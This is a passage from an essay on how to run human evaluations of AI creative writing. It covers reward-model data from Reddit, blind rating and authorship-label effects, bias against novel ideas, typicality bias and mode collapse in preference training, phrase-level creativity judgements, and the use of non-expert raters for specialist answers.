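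Vote counts partly reflect luck and timing. Earlier stories have longer to collect votes, so Fein and colleagues used a pair only if the story with more upvotes had appeared later. They removed stories with fewer than ten upvotes, whose counts might mean little, and pairs whose counts differed by less than 25%. The longer story still won in 65% of the remaining pairs, so they removed more pairs until longer and shorter stories won about equally often.

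They checked these corrections by training a small reward model on less carefully filtered data. Without the timing rule, it matched the preferences in the test pairs at most 65% of the time. With the timing rule but no length correction, it reached 70% and usually scored the longer story higher. Their best reward model, which was larger and trained on the fully corrected data, reached 78%. Because the test pairs had gone through the same corrections, these results can't show whether the corrections removed every bias that matters.

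Some biases probably remain. Fein and colleagues acknowledge that upvotes can reflect an author's reputation or the forum's social dynamics. An earlier version of *LitBench* (2025) described the test pairs as "debiased, human-labeled", but the published abstract describes them only as coming from Reddit.

Upvotes also measure something different from ratings. Someone who upvotes a story may never have seen the story it is paired with in the dataset, and so may not have compared the two. People who got bored after a paragraph and left may not have voted, while a paid rater has to finish the story and give an opinion. Votes are therefore better evidence of what pleases people who came to the forum to enjoy themselves. A rating session also captures the opinions of people who would have stopped reading.

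Fein and colleagues read 50 of the pairs and found that the winners often had a twist or an unexpected joke. One prompt asked for a story with a twist in 50 words or fewer. In the winning story, a singer bows to thunderous applause, then opens her microphone, pours out shampoo and washes her hair. The losing stories were more often dry or confusing than ungrammatical.

Some reward models wrote out their reasoning before choosing a story, and this lowered their agreement with the votes to 72%. Perhaps the voters were responding to something hard to explain, such as whether a joke was funny, but a language model's difficulty in explaining a vote is only weak evidence about the voter.

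These preferences carried over only weakly to paid readers of AI stories. Fein and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and used their reward model to pick the highest- and lowest-scoring story for each prompt. They asked 46 people in Britain and the United States to compare the two. The readers chose the higher-scoring story 56.4% of the time, a Bradley-Terry gap of only 0.26. The researchers take this as confirmation that the reward model works on new stories. It does seem to have learned something useful, but a developer who relied on it would often choose the story that readers liked less.

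The reward model did worse on most of the tests that Chakrabarty and colleagues built from edited drafts of largely AI text. It agreed with the human preference in 67% of cases on one test, but only 47% to 54% on the other four, where guessing would give 50%. Those tests measure something different, because their readers compare versions of a passage, while Reddit users respond to whole stories. Researchers still use the Reddit pairs as a general measure of taste in creative writing, including in *EnGRICH* (2026), which is about grading models trained with human critiques. A high LitBench score is better understood as a sign that a model can predict what users of one forum enjoy.

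### Advertising professionals

For *Creativity Benchmark*, Bhat, Browne and Bingemann (2025) used professional bodies in several countries to recruit 678 volunteers who judge ideas for a living in advertising, marketing and strategy. The volunteers compared 11,012 pairs of outputs that 16 AI models had written for 100 brands.

For each task, the models had to produce a surprising insight in fewer than ten words, a campaign idea in fewer than 50, or a "wild idea" that was unconventional but still suited the brand. Each volunteer saw a brand, a task and two answers in random order, and learned which models had written them only after choosing. Volunteers could also say that the answers were too similar or that they weren't sure. Like Amabile's judges, they got no definition of creativity.

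The models finished close together. DeepSeek Chat came first with a strength of 0.18, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old model included for comparison, came last with −0.27. That gap of 0.45 means that DeepSeek Chat should beat GPT-3.5 Turbo about 61% of the time. The order also depended on the task and the judges. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came first on wild ideas but did comparatively badly on insights, where GPT-4o was among the leaders. Volunteers in the United States favoured OpenAI's o3, which ranked lower in Britain and Australia. With differences this small, some of these changes in order may be due to chance.

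Bhat and colleagues, who work for Springboards.ai, an AI company, conclude that the models have similar creative ability and that agencies should choose between them on other grounds, such as cost and control over a brand's voice. But the result could also mean that the volunteers disagreed about what a good idea is. If half of them loved one model's ideas and half loved another's, the two models would have equal strengths even though every volunteer had a clear favourite. Ten words may also leave little room for one model to outdo another. Showing the same pairs to many volunteers would help to separate these explanations, because it would show whether volunteers were divided on every pair or mostly agreed on each winner, with each model winning about equally often.

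A ranking that leaves out draws doesn't show how often raters saw no difference. Bhat and colleagues fitted their ranking only to the comparisons in which a volunteer chose a winner. If a model wins 14 comparisons, loses six and draws 20, leaving out the draws gives it a log-odds lead of 0.85, the same as if it had won 14, lost six and drawn none. An evaluator who leaves out draws should therefore publish how many there were.

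The volunteers averaged about 16 comparisons each, and after 15 they could see a provisional ranking of the models based on their own choices. This was an easy way to encourage people to continue, but it also showed them which models they had been favouring. It would be safer to show the ranking only when a volunteer has finished.

### Why raters shouldn't know who wrote an output

Bhat and colleagues hid the models' names because knowing who wrote something can change what people think of it. An AI label lowered readers' ratings in the experiment on poetry, and many other experiments have found something similar. PsyPost's *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* reports on a set of 16 experiments with 27,491 participants. Chu and Liu (2024) found in three experiments that when a story was labelled as AI-written, readers were less absorbed in it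 and mentally argued with it more, regardless of who had written it.

A more recent experiment separates the effect of the label from the effect of the text. Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University published it in *Judgment and Decision Making* in 2026. According to the press report quoted in the forum thread *Study: AI-generated stories rated better quality than human-written ones*, they gave each of 1,682 adults a single short story from a set of six. People had written half of the set and ChatGPT the other half, and the stories formed pairs on similar themes, one human and one AI in each pair. The researchers told every participant whether a human or an AI had written the story, but this was sometimes false.

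The experiment put both true and false labels on each kind of story, so the researchers could measure the effect of the story separately from the effect of the label. If every label had been true, nobody could have told whether a low rating for an AI story came from the story or the label.

Readers rated the AI stories 6% higher for quality and 8% higher for engagement, according to Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line* (2026). They also rated stories higher when the label named a human author, whether or not the label was true. They gave the highest ratings to AI stories they believed a person had written, according to The Star's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026).

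An evaluator who used true labels would therefore have underestimated the AI stories' lead, because the AI label would have lowered their scores. The finding about labels is better supported than the finding about authors. The researchers could compare readers of the same story under different labels, but they had only three AI stories and three human ones. A single dull story by a human author could have lowered the human average.

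*Bot or not*, a preprint of the research, reports the same two effects and lists 1,498 participants for the first experiment. In two further experiments, 905 people read both kinds of story and guessed who had written each, and they did no better than chance. Those who said they knew a lot about AI guessed somewhat better, but those who said they knew a lot about fiction did not.

### Hiding the name doesn't stop people guessing

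Even when authorship is hidden, raters may guess whether a person or an AI wrote an output. Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2022), in *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, found that people take contractions, first-person pronouns and family topics as signs of a human author. These signs are unreliable, and the researchers showed that an AI system could use them to seem more human than people do.

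If raters guess at random who wrote each output, their guesses add noise to the ratings without favouring any model. Guesses based on one model's habits can favour that model. Suppose one model writes "I don't think Grandma knew" and its rival writes "It is unlikely that the grandmother was aware". Raters may take the first model for a person and give it the higher ratings that go with a human label, though its sentence may also just be better. Asking raters who they think wrote each output, after they have finished all their ratings, would show whether their guesses were linked to their scores. Asking earlier would encourage them to search the remaining outputs for clues.

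There is also an argument against hiding the author at all. *Everyone prefers human writers, including AI* (2025) points out that what a text means to readers depends partly on who they think wrote it and why. For example, the recipient of a condolence note may value it mainly as a sign that a friend sat down and thought about them, and may feel cheated on learning that an AI wrote it. A blind rating can't measure that part of the note's value.

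In most evaluations, the choice to hide authorship should depend on the question. Hiding it suits an evaluator who wants to know which model writes better notes. If the question is how recipients will feel about notes they know an AI wrote, the evaluator should label the notes truthfully, use a separate group of raters, and report those results separately. Pooling scores from raters who saw the label with scores from raters who didn't would not answer either question.

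### What raters expect of a system

When every output comes from an AI model, the model's name can have a similar effect. Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, had 162 people work with one of six models from OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude families. Beforehand, each person saw a web page introducing a model, with its name and scores for reasoning, speed and creativity. A third saw a page for the model they were using, a third saw one for a better model, and a third saw one for a worse model. Someone using GPT-3.5, for instance, might believe it was GPT-5.

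The participants then did three tasks with the model. They tried to reproduce a picture, drafted a message about a sales job, and made up funny phrases from sets of letters, such as "Prolific Users Get Tired" for PUGT. They rated the model's intelligence and usefulness before and after.

Before using the model, people who had read the flattering description rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, against 4.79 for those who had read the unflattering one. Using the model narrowed the gap but did not close it. The quality of the finished work depended on which model people used, and the description had no detectable effect on it. How much people changed their opinion of the model had little to do with the quality of their work and much more to do with whether the model had met their expectations and how confident they felt working with it.

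These ratings were of a system after a long session, so the experiment doesn't show how much a model's name would change the score of a single poem. The experiment could also have missed a small effect of the description on quality, because GPT-5 scored the finished work and its scores agreed with human raters about as well as the humans agreed with each other, which was not very closely.

Still, the results are a good reason to hide model names even from raters who have no strong feelings about AI in general. Someone who has read that a new model is brilliant may be disappointed by a decent story, or may look harder for its merits. Morabito and colleagues recommend hiding the model's identity or measuring expectations so that the evaluator can account for them. Hiding the identity is harder when people chat with a model for an hour than when they read finished outputs, since regular users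 may recognise its style.

### Suspicion after an award

A dispute over the 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize shows how hard it is to judge a text once people doubt who wrote it. The Commonwealth Foundation gives the prize to one writer from each of five regions, then chooses an overall winner. AI News' *Literary prizewinners are facing AI allegations* (2026) reports that the literary magazine *Granta* published the regional winners on 12 May, and that within days readers became suspicious of "The Serpent in the Grove" by Jamir Nazir of Trinidad and Tobago.

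Some people said the story had the marks of AI writing, and others put passages through AI detectors. Dawn's *Short story contest marred by ‘AI allegations’* (2026) reports that the foundation had announced a review of its selection process by 20 May. Shortlisted authors had twice declared that they hadn't used AI, and confirmed it when the foundation contacted them again, according to Particle News' *Two Commonwealth short story prize winners face unresolved AI authorship claims*. The detector results and expert readers' opinions conflicted. Creamer and Down's *AI authorship allegations cast doubt on Commonwealth short story prize winner* reports that Sigrid Rausing, *Granta*'s publisher, accepted that the judges might have given a prize to an AI story but said the truth might never be known. It also reports that neither *Granta* nor the foundation had reached a definite conclusion, so the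 claim that Nazir used AI remains an allegation.

The judges had thought the story the best from its region. After the accusations, Kevin Jared Hosein, a former overall winner of the prize, wrote that "the storytelling is quite poor", according to Repeating Islands' *Commonwealth short story winner accused of using AI* (2026). He may well have thought so anyway, since writers often disagree with prize juries, but nobody can now find out what he would have written without the accusations.

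The same could happen in an evaluation if one rater tells the others that an output "sounds like ChatGPT". Raters should therefore submit their scores before they talk to each other. If a rumour spreads during a session, the evaluator should separate the ratings made before it from those made after, and bring in new raters who haven't heard it, because asking the original raters to forget it is unlikely to work.

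### A protocol for the session

The following steps are for a session in which raters compare pairs of stories, but most would also suit a session with scores alone.

1. **Keep the prompt in view.** Raters should see it beside both outputs the whole time, along with any notes about the intended reader.

2. **Start with practice items that don't count.** Half a dozen pairs are enough to teach raters how to use the form and to show them the range of quality. One pair should include a story with a confusing opening that makes sense by the end. The evaluator can correct a rater who has misread the prompt, but shouldn't announce which story is better, because that would teach raters the evaluator's taste.

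3. **Randomise the order.** Each rater should get the pairs in a different sequence, as Amabile's judges did, and each model's output should appear on the left about half the time. Names, logos and any other clues to the author should be absent.

4. **Allow enough time to read.** Two stories of 550 words, the average length in LitBench, take between four and five minutes at 240 words a minute. Two stories as long as those in *Art or Artifice?* take nearly 12, which is more than the ten minutes that one of Google's raters had for a whole task. Payment per pair rewards haste, so it is better to pay by the hour and let raters stop before they are tired.

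5. **Let raters say that they can't judge.** This answer is different from a tie. A rater who thinks two stories are equally good has an opinion, while one who doesn't know the author that both stories imitate has none. Suppose that 20 raters have to choose, and ten of them have no idea. If the other ten split eight to two and the rest toss coins, the likely result is 13 to seven. A real preference of 80% has shrunk to 65%, a problem that belongs with other ratings that express no real preference. The evaluator should publish how often raters used the option, since an output that many people can't judge may be incomprehensible.

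6. **Ask for the choice first, then the scores and reasons.** The rater picks a story, gives each one an overall score out of five, and explains the choice in two or three sentences that point to particular lines. The scores show whether the winner was any good and whether the raters were divided, as they were over story Q. The reasons show which standard the rater applied. Asking for the choice first makes it less likely that a rater will pick whichever story is easier to write about.

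## Telling original writing from the familiar and from nonsense

Even in a well-run session, some raters can mark a story down because it is unfamiliar, while others reward a sentence for being strange without asking whether it means anything. Psychologists have studied the first mistake for longer, though mostly with inventions and research proposals instead of stories.

### Looking for the one right answer

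People often ask for creative ideas and then turn them down. Mueller, Melwani and Goncalo (2010), in *The Bias Against Creativity*, suggested that uncertainty is part of the reason. A new idea may not work, and people who already feel uncertain want to feel less so.

In their first experiment, they told 28 of 73 participants that they might win extra money in a random lottery, to make them feel uncertain. All the participants then took an Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly people sort words when two categories share a keyboard key. Someone who is faster when "novel" shares a key with "vomit" than with "cake" is supposed to have a negative association with creativity. On this test, the lottery group slightly favored practicality over creativity, while the other participants slightly favored creativity. When asked directly, both groups said they liked creativity about as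 much as practicality.

The second experiment is closer to what raters do. Half of 140 students wrote an essay arguing that every problem has only one correct solution, and the other half argued that every problem has more than one. They all then rated the creativity of an idea for a running shoe whose fabric changes thickness to cool the foot and reduce blisters. Ratings averaged 5.06 out of 7 among students who had argued for one solution and 5.76 among the others. The gap is about 0.7 standard deviations, which is large given that the groups differed only in which position they had argued.

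A score of 5.06 is hardly a rejection, however, and nobody had to decide whether to make the shoe. The students also rated only one idea, so the essay may have made them harsher about everything. Having them rate a second, more ordinary shoe would have shown whether the creative one suffered more. The hidden bias also explains little of the gap. When Mueller and colleagues accounted for it, the estimated effect of the essay fell only from 0.64 points to 0.56.

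The essay was a form of priming, in which one task is supposed to influence how people do the next, and several priming studies from the 2000s have failed to replicate. Replication Index cites a 2016 analysis of 133 studies that primed people with words, which found an average effect of about a third of a standard deviation. A later reanalysis reached a much less favorable conclusion. Writing an essay is a stronger treatment than reading a few words, so these doubts may not apply to the shoe study. But its effect was twice the usual size and came from one group of students, so other researchers need to confirm it.

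A rater who has spent the morning checking factual answers may keep looking for a single correct answer in a batch of poems. It takes little effort, and is still worthwhile, to tell raters in the instructions for the poems that a prompt may have several good answers that look nothing alike.

### Novel grant proposals

In a larger experiment, reported in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) helped a US medical school run a grant competition for research ideas about endocrine disease. It attracted 150 proposals of about six pages each. The researchers recruited 142 of the school's faculty and gave each 15 randomly assigned proposals, without the authors' names, to score from 1 to 10 for likely impact.

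To measure novelty, Boudreau and colleagues had a librarian label each proposal with standard medical keywords, then calculated the share of its keyword pairs that had never appeared together in PubMed, a database of biomedical papers. They estimated that the most novel proposal would score 2.67 points lower than an otherwise similar proposal with the least novelty, with an uncertainty range of about 1.4 to 3.9 points.

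That estimate is based on scores falling by the same amount with each increase in novelty, which wasn't true. Scores rose with novelty at first, and most of the fall came from the most novel fifth of proposals. The evaluators seem to have liked new ideas up to a point. The estimate also uses only 689 of the 2,130 scores, because the researchers had enough background information only for proposals from within the university. If each of those proposals had the usual 14 or so evaluators, there were about 50 proposals, and the most novel fifth may have been only about ten.

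The very novel proposals may also have deserved their low scores. Boudreau and colleagues assigned evaluators at random but couldn't do the same with novelty, and they accept that they can't rule out that novel research has worse prospects on average. A new pair of keywords could reflect a connection that other researchers overlooked or one they had good reason to ignore. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that experts gave very novel work low scores than that those scores were wrong.

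Another of its results is more secure because it depends on the random assignment. Evaluators whose own research was closest to a proposal scored it about a point lower than those whose research was furthest away. Boudreau and colleagues think specialists notice more faults. A poet rating AI outputs might likewise be harder on sonnets than a novelist would. If one model's sonnets went mostly to poets, that model would look worse than it is, so every rater should see outputs from all the models.

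People also seem to disagree more about novel ideas. Wayne Johnson and Devon Proudfoot studied business pitches from the television programme *Shark Tank*, films at the Sundance festival, abstract art and unusual sandwiches, according to Nautilus' *Why We Reject New Ideas*. The University of Utah reports that the newer the idea, the more people's opinions of it differed. "People interpret disagreement as risk," Johnson says in *The fate of novel ideas* (2024). An evaluator who discards every output with widely spread scores because the ratings seem unreliable will therefore tend to discard the most original ones.

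### Typicality bias

Grant evaluators have a reason to be cautious, because a bad idea can waste the grant. Someone rating a poem doesn't face that risk, but may still prefer familiar text because it is easier to read. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) call this typicality bias and argue that it is a major reason AI models produce repetitive output. They cite earlier psychological findings that people tend to like what they have encountered before, and to judge a statement truer and better when it is easier to process.

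To test this on real ratings, they measured how typical a text is with a base model, a language model trained to predict text but not yet trained on people's preferences. The model gives a high probability to words that usually follow one another, so a text with a high average probability per token (a word or part of a word) is a typical one.

The ratings came from HelpSteer, a public dataset in which people scored AI answers for correctness and for overall helpfulness. *Verbalized Sampling* describes how the researchers formed 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt that had the same correctness score. If people cared only about correctness, typicality should have made no difference to which answer in a pair they found more helpful. The researchers fitted this formula for the reward, meaning the value that a rater places on an output y:

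r(y) = r_true(y) + a log p(y)

Here r_true is how good the output really is, p is the base model's probability, and a is the strength of the typicality bias. The researchers estimated a at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, each with a standard error of 0.07. An a of 0.57 means that if the tokens in one answer are on average twice as probable as those in another, raters find the first more helpful about 60% of the time. The estimates were lower, at 0.46 and 0.49, when the researchers used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for differences in correctness.

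These numbers make it fairly certain that raters prefer typical answers, but that preference may not all be bias. Of two equally correct answers, one may be better organised or have fewer awkward phrases, and a base model usually assigns a higher probability to good grammar than to bad. A rater who prefers the clearer answer hasn't made a mistake. Length could also play a part, since the early sentences of a long answer make the later ones easier to predict, and the analysis adjusted for correctness but not for length. The raters were also judging helpfulness, and might respond differently to a poem.

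Zhang and colleagues checked three other collections of ratings as well as a version of HelpSteer. Across five base models, the preferred answer was the more probable one about 52% to 62% of the time. They didn't match these pairs for correctness, so some preferred answers may have been more probable because they were right. GPT-4 rather than people provided the ratings in one collection, and another mixed sources. The effect was smallest for people's ratings of summaries, at two to six percentage points above 50%.

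A better test for creative work would pair a typical story with an unusual one of the same length that trained readers consider equally good, then ask other raters to choose between them. If they chose the typical story 60% of the time, neither length nor quality, as the trained readers judged it, could explain the preference.

### How a slight preference narrows a model

When a developer trains a model on ratings, a small typicality bias can have a larger effect on what the model writes. The training usually balances two aims. The developer wants outputs that earn high rewards but doesn't want the model to drift too far from its starting point, so the training subtracts a penalty for drifting. If b is the weight of the penalty and the starting point is the base model, the ideal result of the training is:

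π(y) ∝ p(y) exp(r(y) / b)

π(y) is the trained model's probability of writing output y. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", because the probabilities still have to be scaled so that they add up to 1. The next step is to replace r(y) with the formula for a biased reward. The exponential of a log p(y) / b is p(y)^(a/b), and multiplying this by the p(y) that is already there gives:

π(y) ∝ p(y)^(1 + a/b) exp(r_true(y) / b)

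If raters have no typicality bias, *a* is zero and the exponent is 1. Any positive *a* raises the exponent above 1, which shifts probability from rare outputs to common ones.

Suppose a model can end its haunted-hotel story in two equally good ways. In the first, the narrator turns out to be the ghost. In the second, the ghost checks out and disputes the minibar bill. The base model is twice as likely to write the first. Because the endings are equally good, the r_true part of the formula is the same for both and cancels out. If a and b are both 0.5, the exponent is 2, so the ratio of their probabilities grows from 2 to 2² = 4. If these were the only endings the model wrote, the narrator would be the ghost in 80% of its stories instead of 67%.

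Even a slight bias can do this. With a at 0.5, raters would choose the first ending about 59% of the time. The trained model would then write the two endings equally often only if the minibar ending were good enough to win two-thirds of its comparisons with an equally familiar rival. If raters had no bias, winning 59% would be enough.

The estimates of 0.57 and 0.65 apply to the average log-probability per token, but the formula uses the log-probability of the whole output, which is a sum over all its tokens, so they can't be used directly as a. For outputs of 100 tokens, they have to be divided by 100, which makes a about 0.006. With b at 0.5, the exponent would then be only 1.01, and b would have to be as low as 0.01 for it to reach 1.57. So the formula shows that typicality bias pushes a model towards familiar text, but these estimates aren't evidence that the effect is large.

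By the same reasoning, the effect should be strongest for short outputs. In an example from *Verbalized Sampling*, five separate requests for a joke about coffee all produce the same one, in which the coffee files a police report because it got mugged. Zhang and colleagues found that outputs vary more when a model is prompted for five jokes together with the probability of each. In creative writing, this kind of prompt made outputs 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse, so the model can evidently still produce the less common ones. Evaluators could use the same kind of prompt to collect unusual outputs for practice items, so that raters see more than the model's most common outputs before they start.

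### Other reasons for repetition

A model can also become repetitive before it is trained on preferences. Developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, and then train it on preferences. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) collected 1,389 very short stories from two families of small models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, at each stage of training. They measured how well an unrelated base model could predict each story. Compared with its stories from before fine-tuning, Zephyr's were 24.9% less surprising per token after supervised fine-tuning and 24.0% less surprising after preference training. For OLMo-2, the figures were 9.2% and 7.0%.

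By this measure, almost all the change came before the preference stage, so typicality bias in the preferences can't explain it. But when each family's own trained model made the predictions, that family's stories scored as more familiar after supervised fine-tuning and more familiar again after training on preferences, so both stages may contribute.

Sometimes a model clearly repeats itself because of the example answers it was trained on. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) cites researchers who investigated an open model that kept writing about a lighthouse and a man called Elias. Those researchers traced this to 3,053 stories in the model's post-training data.

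Training doesn't have to make a model's answers less varied. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, measured how often two answers to the same question match. On questions from public surveys, three of the four models began with answers that matched 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as people's did. After enough supervised fine-tuning on people's answers, all four came close to the human level. On programming problems, some models started out more varied than people and others less, and fine-tuning moved both towards the human level. But the models were trained on human answers, not human preferences, and Skobelev and colleagues accept that collecting more preferences would not remove a bias in them.

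Nik Khah and Bahreini also tested whether training had changed which stories the models chose as judges. Each version picked the better story from pairs written by the other family. If preference training had made the models favor predictable writing, the trained versions should have chosen the more predictable story more often than the base versions did. The estimated increase was less than one percentage point for every trained judge, although with only ten writing prompts they couldn't exclude an increase of about five points for the most unequal pairs. Training had made the models' writing more predictable without much change in their judgments. The experiment didn't test human raters, but it gives a reason not to infer from a model's dull stories that its raters preferred dull writing.

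Before trusting any judge, they also checked that it preferred a story to the same words in random order. Every version of the judge passed when asked which text was better, but every trained version failed when asked which was more creative. One of them chose the scrambled words 87% of the time. A human rater is very unlikely to do that, but might still give a strange sentence more credit than it deserves after being told to look for creativity.

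### Rare phrases and creative ones

Some researchers measure a text's creativity by searching a huge collection of writing for its word sequences. The fewer matches they find, the more novel they consider the text. In *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared this measure with the judgement of professional writers.

They took 50 passages of about 400 words from fiction in *The New Yorker* and had two open models, OLMo and OLMo-2, write 25 passages each with similar content. They recruited 26 writers who had either trained on Master of Fine Arts programmes or published work and earned a master's degree in writing or literature. Three writers read each passage closely, a few words at a time. The writers earned about $100 for ten passages, which took two to three hours.

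The software highlighted about half the expressions in each passage, and the writers answered three questions about each one. Does it make sense on its own? Does it make sense in this passage and flow naturally? Is it unusual, surprising or otherwise original? Saakyan and colleagues counted an expression as creative only if a writer answered yes to all three. The phrase "he tended at cloud finger" fails the first question. A sudden mention of sacrifice at the end of a passage passes the first question but fails the second if nothing earlier leads up to it.

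Including a smaller set of passages by GPT-5 and Claude 4.1, the writers made 8,618 judgements of 2,783 different expressions. Rarer word sequences were more likely to be judged creative, but the writers still judged expressions in the rarest quarter not creative about 91% of the time. A quarter of the expressions they judged creative were more ordinary than average as word sequences. One of these, by a human author, was "that's the bottom of the heart, where blood gathers". A computer search finds nothing unusual in it, because people often write about the bottom of the heart and about blood. The writer who marked it as creative called the metaphor vivid and emotionally foreshadowing, and said it merged the act of writing with the body.

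The 91% is weaker evidence against the measure than it seems, because the writers marked only 7% of all the highlighted expressions as original. Most phrases in a good story just move it along, so a useful measure could still mostly pick out phrases that nobody would call creative. But if it were used to score creativity, it would mostly reward the wrong phrases, including some that make no sense.

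Trying to be unusual also seems riskier for a model than for a person. In the human passages, rare expressions fitted their context as well as common ones did, but in the passages by OLMo and OLMo-2, rarer expressions were less likely to fit. Larger models can make the same mistake. In one GPT-5 passage, someone says morning blessings "in a whisper that embarrassed the chairs". The odds that a writer would call an expression creative were about half as high for GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 as for the human authors. That comparison uses only five passages from each model, and both models are more than a year old.

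The writers agreed less than the published figures suggest. Saakyan and colleagues report a kappa of 0.78 for originality. Their version of kappa assumes raters would agree half the time by chance, so 0.78 means the writers agreed on about 89% of expressions. But two people who each marked 7% of expressions at random would agree on about 87%, because they would both leave most of them unmarked. At least one writer found 21% of the rarest expressions creative. That share would have been about 9% if the writers had agreed perfectly and about 25% if they had chosen independently. They seem to have had similar ideas of how often expressions are creative but seldom picked the same ones.

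One writer's judgment of one phrase is weak evidence, even if the writer is a professional. Sorting phrases into creative and uncreative with any confidence would take a larger panel or a discussion of the reasons. Saakyan and colleagues required writers to give a reason whenever they marked an expression as original, which makes it possible to tell a personal preference from a point that other readers would accept.

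### Three questions for a rater

Raters of AI outputs can use much the same three questions, with slightly different wording:

1. **Is it new?** Have you read this, or something very like it, before?
2. **Does it make sense?** What does it tell the reader, in plain words?
3. **Does it fit?** Does it belong in this text, at this point, for this purpose?

The first question is whether the rater has read the expression before, because asking whether it is original can mix familiarity with approval. The professional writers hardly ever called an expression original if they thought it made no sense, which suggests that they were using "original" as praise. If a rater does that, a "no" could mean either that the expression is stale or that it is bad.

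Suppose a user asks for a realistic short story about a woman clearing out her late father's workshop. The output says that nobody has been in since March, and that his glasses are on the bench beside a clock he had promised to mend. Here are three invented versions of the next sentence:

| Next sentence | Is it new? | Does it make sense? | Does it fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The silence was deafening." | No | Yes | Yes |
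| "She wound the clock and it ran for eleven seconds, which was as far as he had got." | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "The dust was a grammar of almost, conjugating the light." | Yes | No | No |

The clock sentence contains no unusual words, so a search for rare sequences might not find it. Readers can see what the daughter has found, although a clockmaker, which she isn't, could object that a half-mended clock doesn't run for part of a minute. The sentence depends on the glasses and the broken promise that come before it, so it would be hard to move to another story.

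The dust sentence could go in almost any piece. Many raters would admire it at first because it sounds like prizewinning prose. To answer the second question, they have to try to explain it. Light may fall through dust, but it is hard to see what grammar has to do with it. A generous rater might suggest that "almost" refers to the jobs the father never finished. The evaluator can check this reading as they would check a gap in microfiction, by separately asking a few other raters what the sentence means. If several mention unfinished jobs, the first rater's "no" was wrong. This check also protects difficult writing from raters who mistake complexity for incoherence.

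The answers depend on the category. In a parody of literary fiction, the dust sentence might be the best line, because its emptiness would be the joke. Saakyan and colleagues similarly allowed for surreal writing that deliberately doesn't make sense. The clock sentence would be a fault in an inventory of the workshop for the daughter's solicitor.

The evaluator should count a sentence as a merit only if all three answers are yes, and as a fault if it doesn't make sense or doesn't fit. As with the layers of the moon-poem rubric, the evaluator shouldn't add up the answers.

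The remaining sentences make sense and fit but aren't new, and raters can't tell from the three questions which of them are clichés. "His glasses were on the bench" gets the same answers as "The silence was deafening", but only the cliché weakens the story. It is a figure of speech that readers have seen too often for it to make them imagine silence, while the plain sentence still gives them a fact. A rater should mark a familiar phrase as a fault only if it is meant to have an effect that it no longer has. Otherwise raters will mark down plain writing, and a model that learns from their ratings will start adding ornament to every sentence.

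Raters can also judge newness only against what they have read, and one story doesn't show what a model tends to repeat. Mozo Quesada and colleagues collected 44,782 stories from 20 models. In the stories written without an attempt to vary the names, two characters picked at random shared a name about 7% of the time. The name "Elara" can seem imaginative to a rater who sees it only once. The evaluator can find such repetitions more easily than raters can, by counting names, openings and recurring images across all of a model's outputs, and can report them separately from the raters' scores.

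Banning the names that models overuse isn't a good remedy. When Mozo Quesada and colleagues gave the models a list of forbidden names, the models soon overused others, and the share of names in use among real people fell by more than half. Raters who automatically mark down every familiar name could have a similar effect. It would be better for them to ask whether the name suits the character. A woman clearing out a workshop, for example, can be called Anne.

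## Rating specialist work: medicine, professional documents and research ideas

A user says that the room spins for half a minute whenever they turn over in bed, and asks what to do. A doctor would probably suspect a common kind of vertigo caused by loose crystals in the inner ear. The usual treatment is to move the patient's head through a series of positions, most often the Epley manoeuvre. Three AI outputs might all explain this clearly but describe different manoeuvres. The first describes the Epley, the second describes the Semont, which doctors also use, and the third describes one that the model made up.

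A rater without medical training could ask whether each medical answer is new, makes sense and fits, and would probably say yes every time. Those questions work for fiction because readers can judge a sentence by its effect on them, but the medical profession sets the standard for medical advice. For example, doctors expect an answer about dizziness to mention the warning signs of a stroke, even if the reader would find a shorter answer more soothing.

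Specialist text also contains factual claims that a rater can check, such as whether doctors use the Semont manoeuvre. Other parts still need judgement, like how far to reassure an anxious person. An answer that is unfamiliar even to a specialist may be wrong, or it may come from research the specialist hasn't read.

### Raters outside their field

In December 2024, Engadget summarised a TechCrunch report about contractors who rated answers from Google's Gemini for the outsourcing firm GlobalLogic. Under the old guidelines, they were supposed to skip a prompt if they lacked critical expertise, for example in coding or mathematics. The new guidelines read, "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge." Contractors had to rate the parts they understood and add a note that they didn't know the field. They could still skip a prompt if much of the information was missing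 or if it contained harmful content that required special consent forms. One contractor objected that skipping had been meant to pass the prompt to someone better qualified.

Google replied that its raters give feedback on style and format as well as content. A spokesperson added that the new wording wouldn't necessarily change Gemini's accuracy, because raters were judging only the parts they understood.

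This defence is partly right. A rater with no medical training can judge whether a frightened patient could follow the instructions for the Epley manoeuvre, perhaps better than a neurologist could. But raters can't always tell which parts they understand. Someone who doesn't know that the third manoeuvre is invented might praise it as thorough because it has the most steps.

The note also helps only if it stays attached to the score. If eight general raters give the invented manoeuvre a 4 out of 5 and two doctors give it a 1, the average is 3.4, which makes an answer no doctor would give look acceptable. The guidelines show what Google asked contractors to do, but not how often they scored answers they couldn't judge or what Google did with their notes.

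### Physicians who write the criteria

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, consists of 5,000 health conversations, with rubrics in which physicians set out what a good answer contains. According to the survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), OpenAI developed it with 262 physicians across 60 countries. This uses expertise efficiently, because a physician can decide once what the answer to the vertigo question needs, and someone with less training can then check any number of outputs for it.

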